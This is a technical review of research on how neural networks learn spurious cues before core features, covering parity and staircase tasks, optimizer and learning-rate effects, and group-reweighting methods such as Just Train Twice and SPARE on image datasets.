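To estimate when XOR overtakes a cue of fixed strength, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze an idealized single neuron. Let v be the size of its cue component and u the size of its XOR component. They set the output weight equal to v, so the logit in favor of the correct label is v(u+v) on majority examples and v(u-v) on minority examples. The neuron classifies the minority examples correctly once u exceeds v.

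While u is negligible, v² settles at the cue-only optimum, log(λ/(1-λ)). The examples then have a total gradient weight of 2λ(1-λ), the same quantity that gives the 4λ(1-λ) slowdown in the earlier calculation. In the model, the XOR component grows exponentially at a rate equal to this total times the square of the output weight:

R = 2λ(1-λ) · log(λ/(1-λ))

If the XOR component starts at u₀, it catches up with the cue after about log(v/u₀)/(ηR) steps. The table gives this time for u₀ = 0.001 and η = 0.05.

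| Agreement rate λ | Total weight 2λ(1-λ) | Squared output weight | Growth rate R | Steps until crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 660 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 1.39 | 0.44 | 320 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 370 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 4.60 | 0.09 | 1,690 |

These times start when the cue reaches its optimum, so they exclude the steps before that. They also ignore the effect of the growing XOR component on the logit. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that this effect changes the crossing time only by an amount that does not depend on u₀, because the XOR component is very small until shortly before the crossing.

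For strong cues, the formula agrees with the direction of the experimental results. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the crossing about 4.6 times later. The factor 4λ(1-λ) alone would give a ninefold slowdown, but in this model a stronger cue also produces a larger output weight, which offsets part of the slowdown.

The formula does not measure delay correctly at lower agreement rates. R peaks near λ = 0.82 and falls to zero at 0.5, which would mean that a network without a useful cue never learns XOR, but Glasgow proved that it does. R falls to zero because the neuron's output weight in the model comes entirely from the cue. In a real network without a cue, the output weight starts at θ or -θ and grows along with the XOR direction. R therefore cannot be compared with the no-cue baseline, and its rise between 0.5 and 0.82 is not evidence that a moderately strong cue speeds up learning.

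The growth equation for the XOR component is also an assumption. The proof gives an upper bound on how fast this component can grow, and the model uses a modified version of that bound as the actual growth rate. But in a neuron whose cue weight determines when it is active, the weights on x1 and x2 receive almost no useful gradient. In the simulations, the two features also appear in separate neurons. A realistic model would need at least one neuron for each feature, with the cue neuron affecting the other only through the shared output.

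LaBonte and Muthukumar describe this analysis as idealized and leave the full network as an open problem. They propose studying the infinite-width limit, where one could track the distribution of cue and XOR components across all neurons instead of tracking each neuron separately.

### Support for the earlier experiments

LaBonte and Muthukumar say their results support four findings by Qiu and colleagues. The support is uneven because much of it comes from the simulations.

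| Earlier finding | Proved for XOR with a one-bit cue | Seen in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger or simpler cues slow the core feature | a very strong cue suppresses XOR up to step T | XOR appears when minority examples are more common |
| Separate neurons learn the two features | no; the cue dominates every neuron up to step T | yes, at lower agreement rates |
| The learning phases can overlap | only that both directions can grow from the start | XOR grows while other neurons retain the cue |
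| The network retains the cue | the cue grows until step T, before XOR is learned | some cue weights remain after XOR is learned |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of cue strength, for which the proof supplies a mechanism. The proof does not address the claim about simpler cues, because its cue always has one bit. It also cannot support the claim that a network retains the cue after learning the core feature, because it does not show that the network learns that feature.

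The simulations show retention, measured by the size of the weights and not with a probe. Qiu and colleagues found that a weak cue, with an agreement rate of about 0.6, partly faded from the hidden layer. LaBonte and Muthukumar report that the network does not completely forget the cue even when minority examples are common, which is compatible with partial fading.

They also argue that the separate groups of neurons justify refitting the last layer, since the new layer can give more weight to the neurons that have learned XOR. This argument applies to the simulations at lower agreement rates. But under the conditions of the theorem, the XOR direction is still tiny in every neuron at step T, so a new last layer would have very little XOR signal to amplify.

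### Obstacles to a proof for higher degrees

The argument depends on the cue having one bit. If the cue were itself a parity of two or more bits, no single bit of it would correlate with the label. The gradient on each cue weight would then depend on the neuron's other weights and start out small, as it does for XOR. The proof would no longer establish the early alignment of signs that gives the cue its head start in every neuron.

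A core parity of higher degree would also make the proof harder. For XOR, each useful neuron only has to align with a single direction, and the proof can measure progress by the size of one component. For a ten-bit parity, the network has to combine neurons that weight the same ten bits but become active at different thresholds. Glasgow cites a conjecture that SGD needs roughly n^(k-1) examples to learn a k-bit parity when k ≥ 2. That is about n for XOR but n⁹ for a ten-bit parity, so a proof would have to control the irrelevant weights for far longer while the core signal remained much weaker.

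The proof also requires fresh batches, Boolean inputs, two layers and a single cue. Even within these limits, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove only that the network learns the cue first and that the cue suppresses the learning of XOR for a time. They do not prove that a full network with a cue later learns XOR, or determine how many extra steps it needs.

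## How the optimizer, learning rate and network change the result

The measured delays come from SGD with one small learning rate, and the proof for XOR also assumes SGD with small steps. In the gradient calculations, a learned cue weakens the gradient on the core bits but preserves their advantage over the irrelevant bits. An optimizer that enlarges weak gradients, or a larger learning rate, might therefore shorten the delay. The two 2025 studies that reuse the Boolean dataset tested these changes, but they compared what networks had learned late in training rather than how long they took to learn the core feature, so they give only indirect evidence about the delay.

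### Adam and SGD on a staircase

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight with small but consistent gradients therefore moves about as fast as one with large gradients.

*The Rich and the Simple* compares the two optimizers on an eight-bit staircase with a one-bit cue, 50 input bits and an agreement rate of 0.9. The three-layer network has a width of 20 and trains on a fixed set of 10,000 examples for 80,000 epochs. The researchers tried several learning rates for each optimizer, kept the best, and averaged five runs. They compared the networks at the lowest training loss that both optimizers reached, so that a closer fit to the training data would not favor either one. They also repeated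 the comparison with different starting weights.

| Starting weights | Test accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, Adam | Decoded core, SGD | Decoded core, Adam | Decoded cue, SGD | Decoded cue, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, full scale | 89.6% | 97.9% | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Normal, one tenth | 96.1% | 97.8% | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Normal, one hundredth | 95.0% | 98.1% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
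| PyTorch default | 95.6% | 97.3% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The paper's main result is the first row, where Adam's lead over SGD is by far the largest, at 8.3 percentage points in test accuracy and 0.36 in decoded core correlation. With the other starting weights, Adam still leads in every row, but only by between 1.7 and 3.1 points in accuracy and about 0.1 in correlation. Much of the difference in the main result reflects how badly SGD does from one particular set of starting weights.

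The interpretation of the test accuracies also depends on the test data, because following the cue alone gives 90% accuracy at the training agreement rate but only 50% on balanced data. *The Rich and the Simple* does not state which kind of test data it uses, but the scores suggest the training agreement rate. In a variant with a nine-bit core, SGD reached a test accuracy of 83.5% and a decoded core correlation of 0.23. On balanced data, 83.5% accuracy would correspond to a core correlation of 0.67. Refitting the last layer on balanced examples should not lower the correlation to 0.23, because the refit could have kept roughly the original weights.

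If the test data carry the cue, SGD's 89.6% accuracy is no better than following that one bit, and the network could be getting every minority example wrong. With Adam, accuracy is 97.9%. Even if the 2.1% of test examples it gets wrong were all minority examples, the network would still classify at least 79% of the minority correctly. For SGD with the other starting weights, the same calculation gives minimums of 50% to 61%.

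Training for longer widens the gap between Adam and SGD. By the end, Adam's test accuracy was about 99% from every start and its decoded core correlation was between 0.94 and 0.96, while SGD had barely changed. In the training curves for the full-scale start, the network learns the cue early with both optimizers. Even with Adam, the network learns the cue first, but it then loses the cue quickly as it learns the core feature. With SGD, it keeps the cue and learns only part of the staircase.

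These results transfer poorly to parities because knowing only some of the bits raises the score on a staircase but leaves it at zero on a parity. A rule that uses only the first four of the eight bits can reach a core correlation of about 0.57, so SGD's decoded score of 0.51 could come from a hidden layer that doesn't represent the later terms. In the nine-bit variant, the first bit alone gives 0.27, slightly more than SGD's 0.23. The researchers also didn't run the comparison without a cue, so Adam may just be better than SGD at learning long staircases from 10,000 examples, whatever the cue.

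### A proof for steps of equal size

*The Rich and the Simple* supports its explanation with a proof about points in a plane. The negative examples form one cluster on the left, and the positive examples form two on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below it. Horizontal position alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the negative cluster and so uses vertical position too.

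The proof compares gradient descent with sign descent, which uses the gradient only for direction and moves every weight by the same amount. Adam reduces to sign descent when its running averages include only the current gradient. With gradient descent, every neuron turns toward the horizontal axis, and the boundary is a straight line. With sign descent, neurons with positive output weights settle on the two diagonals because the smaller gradient on vertical position produces an equally large step, and the boundary bends. In simulations of similar data with Adam, the bent boundary improved test accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

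The theorems about the two optimizers cover only problems with no irrelevant inputs, although such inputs are the main reason a sparse parity is hard to learn. The theorems also use a linear loss, so each example's weight in the gradient stays the same however confidently the network classifies it. The gradient calculations show that a learned cue slows the learning of the core parity by changing those weights, and the theorems leave out this mechanism.

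Moving every weight by the same amount can remove useful information from a parity gradient. In the earlier example with a ten-bit core, a four-bit cue and 21 input bits, the initial push was 0.0008 on core bits and 0.0005 on irrelevant bits. Gradient descent preserves this small difference. Sign descent on the exact gradient would move both kinds of weight by the same amount in the same direction, so the first step would not distinguish core bits from irrelevant ones.

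*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a modified form of sign descent can learn a sparse parity when there is no cue. The network's neurons raise the weighted sum of the inputs to the power k instead of applying a ReLU. For a k-bit parity, the average gradient on each irrelevant weight is zero at the start, because a polynomial of degree k-1 has no correlation with a parity of k+1 bits. Those weights receive only noise, and the algorithm sets any gradient below a threshold to zero before taking the sign. It needs about n^(k-1) examples, compared with n^(k+1) in the earlier theorem from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*.

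Equal steps keep the neurons moving at the same pace. With the power activation, a neuron's gradient depends strongly on the current size of its weights, so without taking the sign, some neurons would move much faster than others. Kou and colleagues note that sign descent behaves like Adam when the steps are small or the running averages have short memories, but their theorem is weak evidence about Adam in the cue experiments. The theorem requires an activation matched to the parity's degree and batches of about n^(k-1) examples, which is some 500 billion for a ten-bit parity on 20 bits. The loss is again linear, so adding a cue to this setting would not reproduce the slowdown from confident predictions.

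### Whether Adam would shorten the delay on a parity

Nobody has published learning times for a parity with a cue under Adam, but the gradient calculations give a rough prediction. Once the network has fitted the cue, the core gradient and its variance both shrink by a factor of 4λ(1-λ), so the noise's standard deviation shrinks only by a factor of 2√(λ(1-λ)).

With very large batches there is almost no noise, so Adam would divide each gradient by its own size and the slowdown would vanish. With batches of 64, the noise at the start of training is about a hundred times larger than the push on a core weight in the 21-bit example. Adam would then mostly divide by the size of the noise, and the average movement of a core weight would fall by 2√(λ(1-λ)).

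| Agreement rate λ | Slowdown with SGD | Slowdown with Adam, small batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 25 | 5 |

The last column gives the best case, because dividing by a common factor enlarges the signal and the noise equally. A learner limited by noise would still need 2.8 times as many examples at λ = 0.9 and 25 times as many at λ = 0.99. Where Adam falls between these limits depends on whether small steps or noisy ones are slowing the core neurons.

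Adam could also help by making neurons change at more similar rates. A hidden weight's gradient is proportional to its neuron's output weight, which tends to be large in neurons that have learned the cue. Neurons with small output weights therefore change slowly under SGD, but Adam largely removes this disadvantage. This is closer to why Kou and colleagues use the sign step.

Running the online parity task with both optimizers, at several agreement rates including 0.5, would test these explanations. If Adam offsets the weak gradient, the ratio of learning time with a cue to learning time without one should be smaller for Adam. If Adam is just faster in general, both times should fall and the ratio should stay about the same.

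### Larger learning rates on the parity task

In their parity experiment, Barsbey and colleagues kept SGD and increased the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.75. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 55.3% to 85.7%, and the core bits had more influence on the predictions. Because the cue is no help on balanced data, the higher accuracy reflects better learning of the core parity.

They also measured how selectively each neuron in the last hidden layer responded to one label, using an index that runs from 0 to about 1. The index is high when a neuron fires for most examples of one class and hardly any of the other. Its average ranged from 0.03 to 0.15 across the learning rates, so individual neurons remained unselective even in the better networks. This is unsurprising because a network can compute a parity by combining many neurons that are each nearly uncorrelated with the label.

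Barsbey and colleagues do not give the number of core or cue bits in their parity experiment, and they describe the network as having three hidden layers in the main text but two in the supplement. They averaged at least three runs per setting. On a dataset of colored digits, they found that training beyond perfect training accuracy barely changed test accuracy. But image classifiers are not known for the long delays that small networks show on parities, so the parity networks with low learning rates might still have improved with more training.

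The gain may also have little to do with the cue. A large learning rate might help a network find any parity from 10,000 examples, and there is no run at λ = 0.5 to check this. Learning time needs the same comparison. With SGD, larger steps should speed up training with and without the cue, at least until training becomes unstable, so they would reduce the number of epochs but not necessarily the delay relative to the baseline.

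### Confident mistakes

Barsbey and colleagues propose a mechanism that involves the cue. Large steps make the weights and logits grow quickly, so a network that follows the cue produces large wrong logits on minority examples. The logistic loss grows with the size of a wrong logit and shrinks exponentially with the size of a right one, so the minority examples come to dominate the loss. They prove that if the logits of such a network grow by a factor k, the ratio of minority to majority loss grows like k·e^(αk), where α is a positive constant.

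When λ = 0.9 and the network's logit is g times the cue, g = 2.2 gives the best prediction possible from the cue alone.

| Cue logit g | Minority share of the loss | Minority share of the gradient weight | Core gradient, relative to no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 32% | 23% | 0.63 |
| 2.2 | 71% | 50% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 87% | 69% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 0.21 |

Minority examples do come to dominate the total weight, as the proposition states, but this happens because majority examples lose weight faster than minority examples gain it, so the total falls. For neurons that have not learned the cue, the signal from the core parity is therefore weaker at g = 5 than at g = 2.2, so overconfidence does not by itself speed up the search for the core bits.

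The gradients from the majority and minority examples cancel when the network's reliance on the cue is at its optimum. Above the optimum, the minority examples' gradient is larger, so training reduces the cue's contribution. This correction is limited because, when λ = 0.9, λ-p cannot fall below -0.1, whereas it starts at 0.4 when the network first begins to learn the cue. A large learning rate compensates by turning a moderate gradient into a large change in the weights.

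Barsbey and colleagues describe the effect as a repeated reset, in which the network relies too much on the cue, makes confident mistakes, then takes a large step that disrupts the neurons responsible. A second proposition supports part of this account. It divides the network into a core part, a cue part and a remainder, and shows that the gradient on the cue part outgrows that on the core part exponentially as the logits grow. The proposition assumes that the core part has already settled into a stable rule, so it may explain why the core part survives such steps, but not how the network first finds the core parity.

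A large learning rate is also what makes overshooting likely. Near the cue-only optimum, the change in g at each step is roughly ηK(λ-p). Here η is the learning rate, p is the probability that the network assigns to the cue's answer, and K measures how strongly the logit responds to a change in the weights. A small increase in g reduces λ-p by λ(1-λ) times that increase. The step therefore overshoots when

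ηK > 1/(λ(1-λ))

or about 11 at λ = 0.9. In the timing experiments of Qiu and colleagues, momentum roughly doubles the learning rate of 0.0001, so K would have to exceed about 55,000. At a learning rate of 0.75, a K of 15 is enough. The approximation treats the whole network as a single number and ignores noise from the batches, but the two thresholds are so far apart that the experiments may well fall on opposite sides.

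Qiu and colleagues assume that the cue neurons are stable and close to the optimum, while Barsbey and colleagues assume that they are unstable. These assumptions could be compatible, because stable cue neurons are plausible with very small steps and unstable ones with steps at least a hundred times as large. If so, the finding that the cue persists at high agreement rates may depend on the learning rate.

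The direct evidence for the resets comes from image datasets. In several of them, networks reached higher balanced accuracy when minority examples had made up a larger share of the batch loss at its peak. The mechanism predicts this correlation, but the learning rate could also raise both quantities separately. In a network trained on colored digits at a high learning rate, neurons that mainly responded to the cue often switched during training, while those that mainly responded to the core feature rarely did. On the parity task, nobody has tracked the minority share of the loss or followed individual cue neurons at high learning rates. Recording g during such runs would show whether it rises above 2.2 and then drops, and whether the core weights start to grow after each drop.

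### Depth and weight decay

Qiu and colleagues trained networks of several depths on the Boolean tasks and found the same general behavior in all of them. They plotted the learning curves but gave no learning times by depth. The results therefore support the claim that networks learn the cue before the core feature, but they do not show whether depth changes the length of the delay. Depth also changes how fast a network learns a parity without a cue, so each depth would need its own baseline without the cue.

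They also varied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but the cue remained in the network at high agreement rates. The loss formula suggests why weight decay is a poor way to remove a strong cue. Weight decay limits the network's confidence in the core parity, and the best cue contribution is larger when that confidence is low. At λ = 0.9, the core neurons must move the logit by about 1.4 to outweigh a cue at its best value, so a penalty strong enough to keep them below that level could leave the network following the cue. The penalty would also shrink the cue's weights, but a four-bit cue needs fewer neurons than a ten-bit parity and probably less total weight to move the logit as far.

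Weight decay could also help. On a fixed dataset, it discourages the large weights that a network may need to memorize individual minority examples. Kou and colleagues' algorithm uses it to shrink the weights on irrelevant bits, which makes the parity easier to isolate. These effects oppose each other, and their balance probably changes with the agreement rate and the size of the dataset, so testing a single setting would not settle whether weight decay shortens the delay.

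### Width

The number of hidden neurons, or width, is the least tested part of the network. Qiu and colleagues suggest that cue neurons could crowd out the core parity in a small network, but they report no experiment that varies width. The two 2025 studies used widths of 20 and 200 but different core features, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of width.

Without a cue, a wider network can learn the parity from fewer examples. Kou and colleagues summarize a theorem by Edelman and colleagues about networks whose neurons each start with nonzero weights on only m of the n input bits. For a k-bit parity, the required width grows like (n/m)^k and the number of examples like (m/k)^(k-1)·n²·log n. For a three-bit parity on 50 bits, reducing m from 50 to 10 multiplies the width by 125 and divides the number of examples by 25. A wider network is more likely to contain a neuron that starts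 with weights on the parity's bits and few others.

A cue should not cancel the benefit of extra width. The factor 4λ(1-λ) does not depend on width, as long as enough neurons remain outside the cue subnetwork. Extra width might therefore shorten the learning time by a similar proportion with and without the cue, leaving the relative delay about the same.

The earlier count was eleven neurons for a ten-bit core and five for a four-bit cue, so a network of 12 neurons could represent either feature, but not both in separate groups. If capacity is the obstacle, this network should sometimes learn the core parity at λ = 0.5 but fail at high agreement rates even with unlimited fresh data, while a network of several hundred neurons should show only a delay. Very small networks often fail on difficult parities anyway, so a shorter core, such as three bits, would make the comparison more practical.

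## Comparisons with staircase functions and image datasets

A network that has learned all but one of a parity's bits still predicts no better than chance. For most features of images and text, partial learning does improve prediction, so the delay might be specific to parities. Qiu and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments with staircase functions, where partial learning also helps, and with several image datasets.

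### How a network climbs a staircase

As before, a staircase function is +1 when the sum x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 + ... is at least zero and -1 otherwise. Its degree is the number of terms. With three bits, the terms are x1, x1x2 and x1x2x3. On random strings they behave like three independent coin tosses, so the function is a majority vote among them. Putting them into the earlier formula for the majority of three gives

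sc₃(x) = ½x1 + ½x1x2 + ½x1x2x3 - ½x1x3

The first bit alone therefore matches the label on 75% of strings. The table shows the best a learner can do with only some of the bits.

| Bits known | Staircase: best accuracy | Staircase: lowest loss | Parity: best accuracy | Parity: lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 0.69 |
| x1 | 75% | 0.56 | 50% | 0.69 |
| x1 and x2 | 75% | 0.35 | 50% | 0.69 |
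| all three | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Adding x2 does not raise accuracy on the staircase, but it separates the certain cases from the uncertain ones. The first two terms agree and determine the vote when x2 is +1, but they cancel when x2 is -1, so the result depends on the third term. The loss on the staircase therefore falls with every bit, while the loss on the parity stays at 0.69 until the learner has all three bits.

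Learning each step of the staircase also makes the next one easier to find. If a neuron has already learned x1 and is active only when x1 is +1, the push on its weight for x2 is the average of y·x2, with inactive examples counted as zero. On the staircase, the push is 0.25 for x2, -0.25 for x3, and zero for irrelevant bits. On the parity x1x2x3, the push is zero for x2 and x3 as well, so having learned x1 doesn't help the neuron find them.

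In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained the same five-layer network on a ten-bit staircase and a ten-bit parity, each with 30 input bits. The staircase was the plain sum of its terms, without a threshold. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, and its Fourier coefficients rose in order from the shortest term to the longest. It made no measurable progress on the parity. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent on ordinary networks would also fail on a long staircase with many of its lower steps removed.

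Qiu and colleagues write that the complexity of learning a staircase grows polynomially with its degree, whereas that of learning a parity grows exponentially. The polynomial guarantee of Abbe and colleagues applies to deep networks trained one layer at a time. For two-layer networks, like the one in most of the Boolean experiments, *The merged-staircase property* (2022) contains a conjecture that the complexity must grow exponentially with the number of relevant bits. In experiments, both kinds of network clearly learn staircases more easily than parities, but polynomial complexity may require a deep network.

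### Cue and core together

In their main staircase experiment, Qiu and colleagues used a 14-bit core, a seven-bit cue and an agreement rate of 0.9. The cue again slowed the learning of the core feature, so the delay does not depend on the core being a parity. Simpler cues again caused longer delays, and the pattern was clearer than for parities, partly because repeated runs hardly differed. The runs were probably consistent because the first steps of a staircase give a strong signal from any starting weights.

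With a four-bit cue and a ten-bit core parity, the network learned the cue first, and its correlation with the core parity stayed near zero for a long time afterwards. On the staircase functions, the network learned both features at once.

The correlations of single bits with the label help to explain this. In a 14-bit staircase, each of the 14 terms, including the first bit on its own, has a correlation of about 0.21 with the label. The first bit of a seven-bit staircase has a correlation of 0.31 with that staircase, and of 0.25 with the label when the staircase agrees with the label at a rate of 0.9.

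| Cue | First core bit and label | First cue bit and label |
|---|---|---|
| seven-bit staircase | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ten-bit staircase | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The two features therefore give about equally strong signals at the start of training, whereas in the earlier parity example the cue's initial advantage was 16 times the core's. With the ten-bit cue, the core's first step gives a slightly stronger signal than the cue's, although the complete cue has fewer steps and predicts 90% of the labels.

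This overlap also limits where the gradient calculations apply. The slowdown factor 4λ(1-λ) is derived for a network that fits the cue before the remaining neurons affect its output. On the staircases, the network never passes through that state, so the factor cannot predict the size of the delay.

The staircases' even degrees are a smaller complication, as with the eight-bit staircase. A network that always answers +1 has a core correlation of 0.21 on the 14-bit staircase. Qiu and colleagues' definition of the dataset requires functions that are +1 exactly half the time, and a thresholded staircase meets this requirement only when its degree is odd.

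### Finding minority examples from an early checkpoint

Several methods for reducing reliance on a cue assume that the network learns the cue first. They stop an initial training run early, use the network's outputs to guess which examples belong to the minority, and give those examples more influence in a second run. They do not require cue labels in the training data.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses the simplest rule, repeating every misclassified example many times in the second network's training data. It sets the stopping time and the number of repeats using a small validation set in which the cue is labeled. On four image and text datasets, the method raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by an average of 16.2 percentage points.

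*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPARE, which groups the examples of each class by the network's output after the first epoch or two, then samples more often from the small clusters. Its theory relies on the network behaving almost like a linear model at the start of training, when a strong linear cue soon dominates the output. A linear model cannot detect a four-bit parity cue, so if SPARE works on the parity task, it does so for a different reason, which is that the network learns the whole cue long before the core.

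Qiu and colleagues paused the first network after every epoch and compared the examples each method picked out with the true minority. Their main measure was the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either. If the first network follows the cue exactly, its mistakes are the minority examples and the score is 1. The table gives illustrative cases for Just Train Twice with 60,000 training examples, 6,000 of them in the minority.

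| First network | Majority examples misclassified | Minority examples misclassified | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue | 0 | 6,000 | 1 |
| Wrong on 5% of the majority, 80% of the minority | 2,700 | 4,800 | 0.55 |
| Wrong on 15% of the majority, 60% of the minority | 8,100 | 3,600 | 0.26 |
| Guesses at random | 27,000 | 3,000 | 0.09 |

Both methods identified the minority well on the parity task. (The caption for these datasets lists a ten-bit cue and a four-bit core, but the rest of the paper gives the reverse, so the numbers are almost certainly swapped.) On two harder tasks, the score stayed below 0.5 at every epoch. One was the 14-bit staircase with a ten-bit cue and 60,000 fixed examples. In the other, the network had to tell cats from dogs in images while a second picture, of a truck or a car, agreed with the label 95% of the time.

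Qiu and colleagues then trained the second network on the best guess from any epoch, which can't be selected without group labels. Accuracy on the worst group was 42% for the staircase and 53% for the images, compared with 50% for random guessing. They do not say which method produced these figures, but they list core correlations for several methods.

| Training | Staircase | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
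| Balanced data from the start | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Biased data, no correction | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| SPARE | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Retraining on the examples with the highest loss | -0.31 | -0.22 |
| Last layer refitted on balanced data | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The corrections that relied on guessed groups gave worse results than leaving the network alone. A low Jaccard score does not fully explain this. In the third case of the earlier table, 31% of the misclassified examples are in the minority, compared with 10% of the training set, so repeating them should still weaken the cue.

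The structure of the staircase may be another reason. A network that has learned only the first bit of a three-bit staircase is wrong on a quarter of all strings. Tripling the weight of those mistakes gives them the same total weight as the correct answers, so x1 no longer predicts the label. This removes the first step and leaves the second network with a harder function to learn. With a heavier weight, x1 would predict the opposite label, which could explain the negative correlations after retraining on the highest losses. Nobody has tested this explanation, but measuring how well x1 predicts the label in the reweighted data would be a simple check.

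These failures come from tasks that Qiu and colleagues designed to be hard, and even balanced training reached only 0.76 and 0.70. Yang and colleagues report large gains in worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks.

| Dataset | Standard training | Classes balanced | Just Train Twice | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 62.8% | 83.1% | 91.6% |
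| CelebA | 47.7% | 46.1% | 81.5% | 90.3% |

Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits whose color usually matches their class, and CelebA contains celebrity portraits in which gender predicts whether the hair is blond. Qiu and colleagues found low Jaccard scores on the natural datasets they tested and doubt that the methods help there, citing earlier work in which balancing the classes did about as well. The second point does not hold on CelebA, where balancing the classes did nothing and both methods added more than 30 points. Their criticism is better supported for cues that are nearly as hard to learn as the core feature, a case that the popular benchmarks mostly leave out.

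### Training curves on images

A "domino" image stacks two pictures, one for the core feature and one for the cue. Such images are the closest image counterpart of the parity task, because the two features occupy separate pixels and an experimenter can choose each one. In the usual version, the core feature is whether a CIFAR photograph shows a truck or a car, and the cue is whether the digit above it is a 0 or a 1.

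Qiu and colleagues report that the training curves for domino images, Colored MNIST and Waterbirds resemble those for the Boolean tasks. The network's predictions follow the spurious cue early in training, and their correlation with the core feature rises later. Just Train Twice and SPARE benefit from this early reliance on the cue.

The image experiments varied the difficulty of the cue while keeping the truck-or-car photographs and an agreement rate of 0.95. The cue was first the digits 0 and 1, then 7 and 9, then pictures of dresses and coats. Harder cues reduced the network's final performance less, which matches the direction of the parity result. But as with parity, a cue need not be trivial to cause harm. In the cats-and-dogs task, a cue made from natural photographs still cut core correlation from 0.70 to 0.375, or from 85% to 69% accuracy on balanced data.

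These experiments measure the network's final performance and cannot give a learning time like the one for parities. That measure requires a core correlation of 0.95, but the truck-or-car networks stayed well below 0.9 because the dataset has only 10,000 photographs and some are ambiguous. A lower score on a fixed dataset might reflect a delay, memorization, or both. The experiments also used Adam on the domino images and SGD on the Boolean tasks, and *The Rich and the Simple* and Barsbey and colleagues found that the optimizer and the learning rate affect how much networks rely on a cue.

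Qiu and colleagues compared randomly initialized ResNet-50 image networks with ones pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. The pretrained networks were less affected by the cue at every level of difficulty, tolerated higher agreement rates, and followed the cue less throughout training. A probe could often decode the core feature from the pretrained networks before they were trained on the new task.

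A pretrained network therefore resembles a parity network whose hidden layer already contains the core neurons. It still has to learn which features to use, but it doesn't need the search for the core feature that takes so long in the parity task. Finding the core feature and learning to use it are hard to study together on Waterbirds, because networks with random starting weights never learn to recognize the birds. The published curves for pretrained networks on Waterbirds can show a shift from relying on the background to relying on the bird, but they can't show a delay in discovering what distinguishes the birds.

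### Shared neurons in image networks

In the Boolean tasks, one can tell from a neuron's weights whether it responds to the core bits or the cue bits. This isn't possible in the image networks, so Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the cue. They counted the neurons with sizable weights in each refit and in both. The column "Expected by chance" gives the expected overlap if the two sets of neurons were drawn independently at random from the 2,048 in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50.

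| Dataset | Core neurons | Cue neurons | In both | Expected by chance | Core score, all neurons | Core score, shared neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 4.7 | 0.834 | 0.779 |
| Domino | 86 | 81 | 5 | 3.4 | 0.804 | 0.800 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 9.7 | 0.814 | 0.792 |

In all three image datasets, the overlap between the neurons selected for the two features is small but slightly larger than chance would produce. Each refit uses only a small part of a wide layer, so even two unrelated selections would share few neurons. Qiu and colleagues take the small overlap as a sign that image networks, like the Boolean ones, keep the two features apart. The counts show that separate neurons are sufficient to read out the two features, which is useful for last-layer retraining, but they are weak evidence that training divides the network into two specialized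 groups. Following the neurons from the start of training, as in the parity experiments, would be a better test.

### What natural data add

In natural data, the core feature and the cue often overlap, as with the negation words in MultiNLI. In a portrait, the pixels that show hair color also show its length and style, which may indicate gender. Learning one feature could then help with learning the other, and the delay might shrink or disappear. Qiu and colleagues leave a more realistic version of their dataset to future work.

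Noisy labels are another difference. In MultiNLI and in CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled as toxic or harmless, human annotators can disagree about the right answer. When they do, no core feature predicts the label on every example. A minority example might be evidence against the cue or a labeling error, and a network cannot easily distinguish the two. Qiu and colleagues found that training curves on such datasets are varied and poorly understood, and they questioned whether the datasets are suitable for studying spurious cues.

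Natural features also have no agreed scale of difficulty. Parities can be ranked by their number of bits, but the order of the domino cues, from digits to clothing, is a convention. Yang and colleagues use a feature's noise relative to its strength, which would not distinguish a two-bit parity from a ten-bit one. Even the assumption that the cue is easier can be doubtful. When Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer on CelebA, the network scored 0.81 on hair color and only 0.58 on gender, the supposedly simple cue, though the network had already trained on hair color, which may have favored that feature. Measuring how long the same untrained network takes to learn each feature alone would apply Qiu and colleagues' own definition of complexity to images.

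A dataset may also contain more than one cue. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object predict whether a car is urban or rural. When Yang and colleagues stopped the first run of Just Train Twice after one epoch, accuracy was 8.1 points lower on cars with an unusual background and 13.3 points lower on cars with an unusual object. Stopping after two epochs changed these gaps to 23.3 and 5.3 points, so correcting for the object left the network more dependent on the background.

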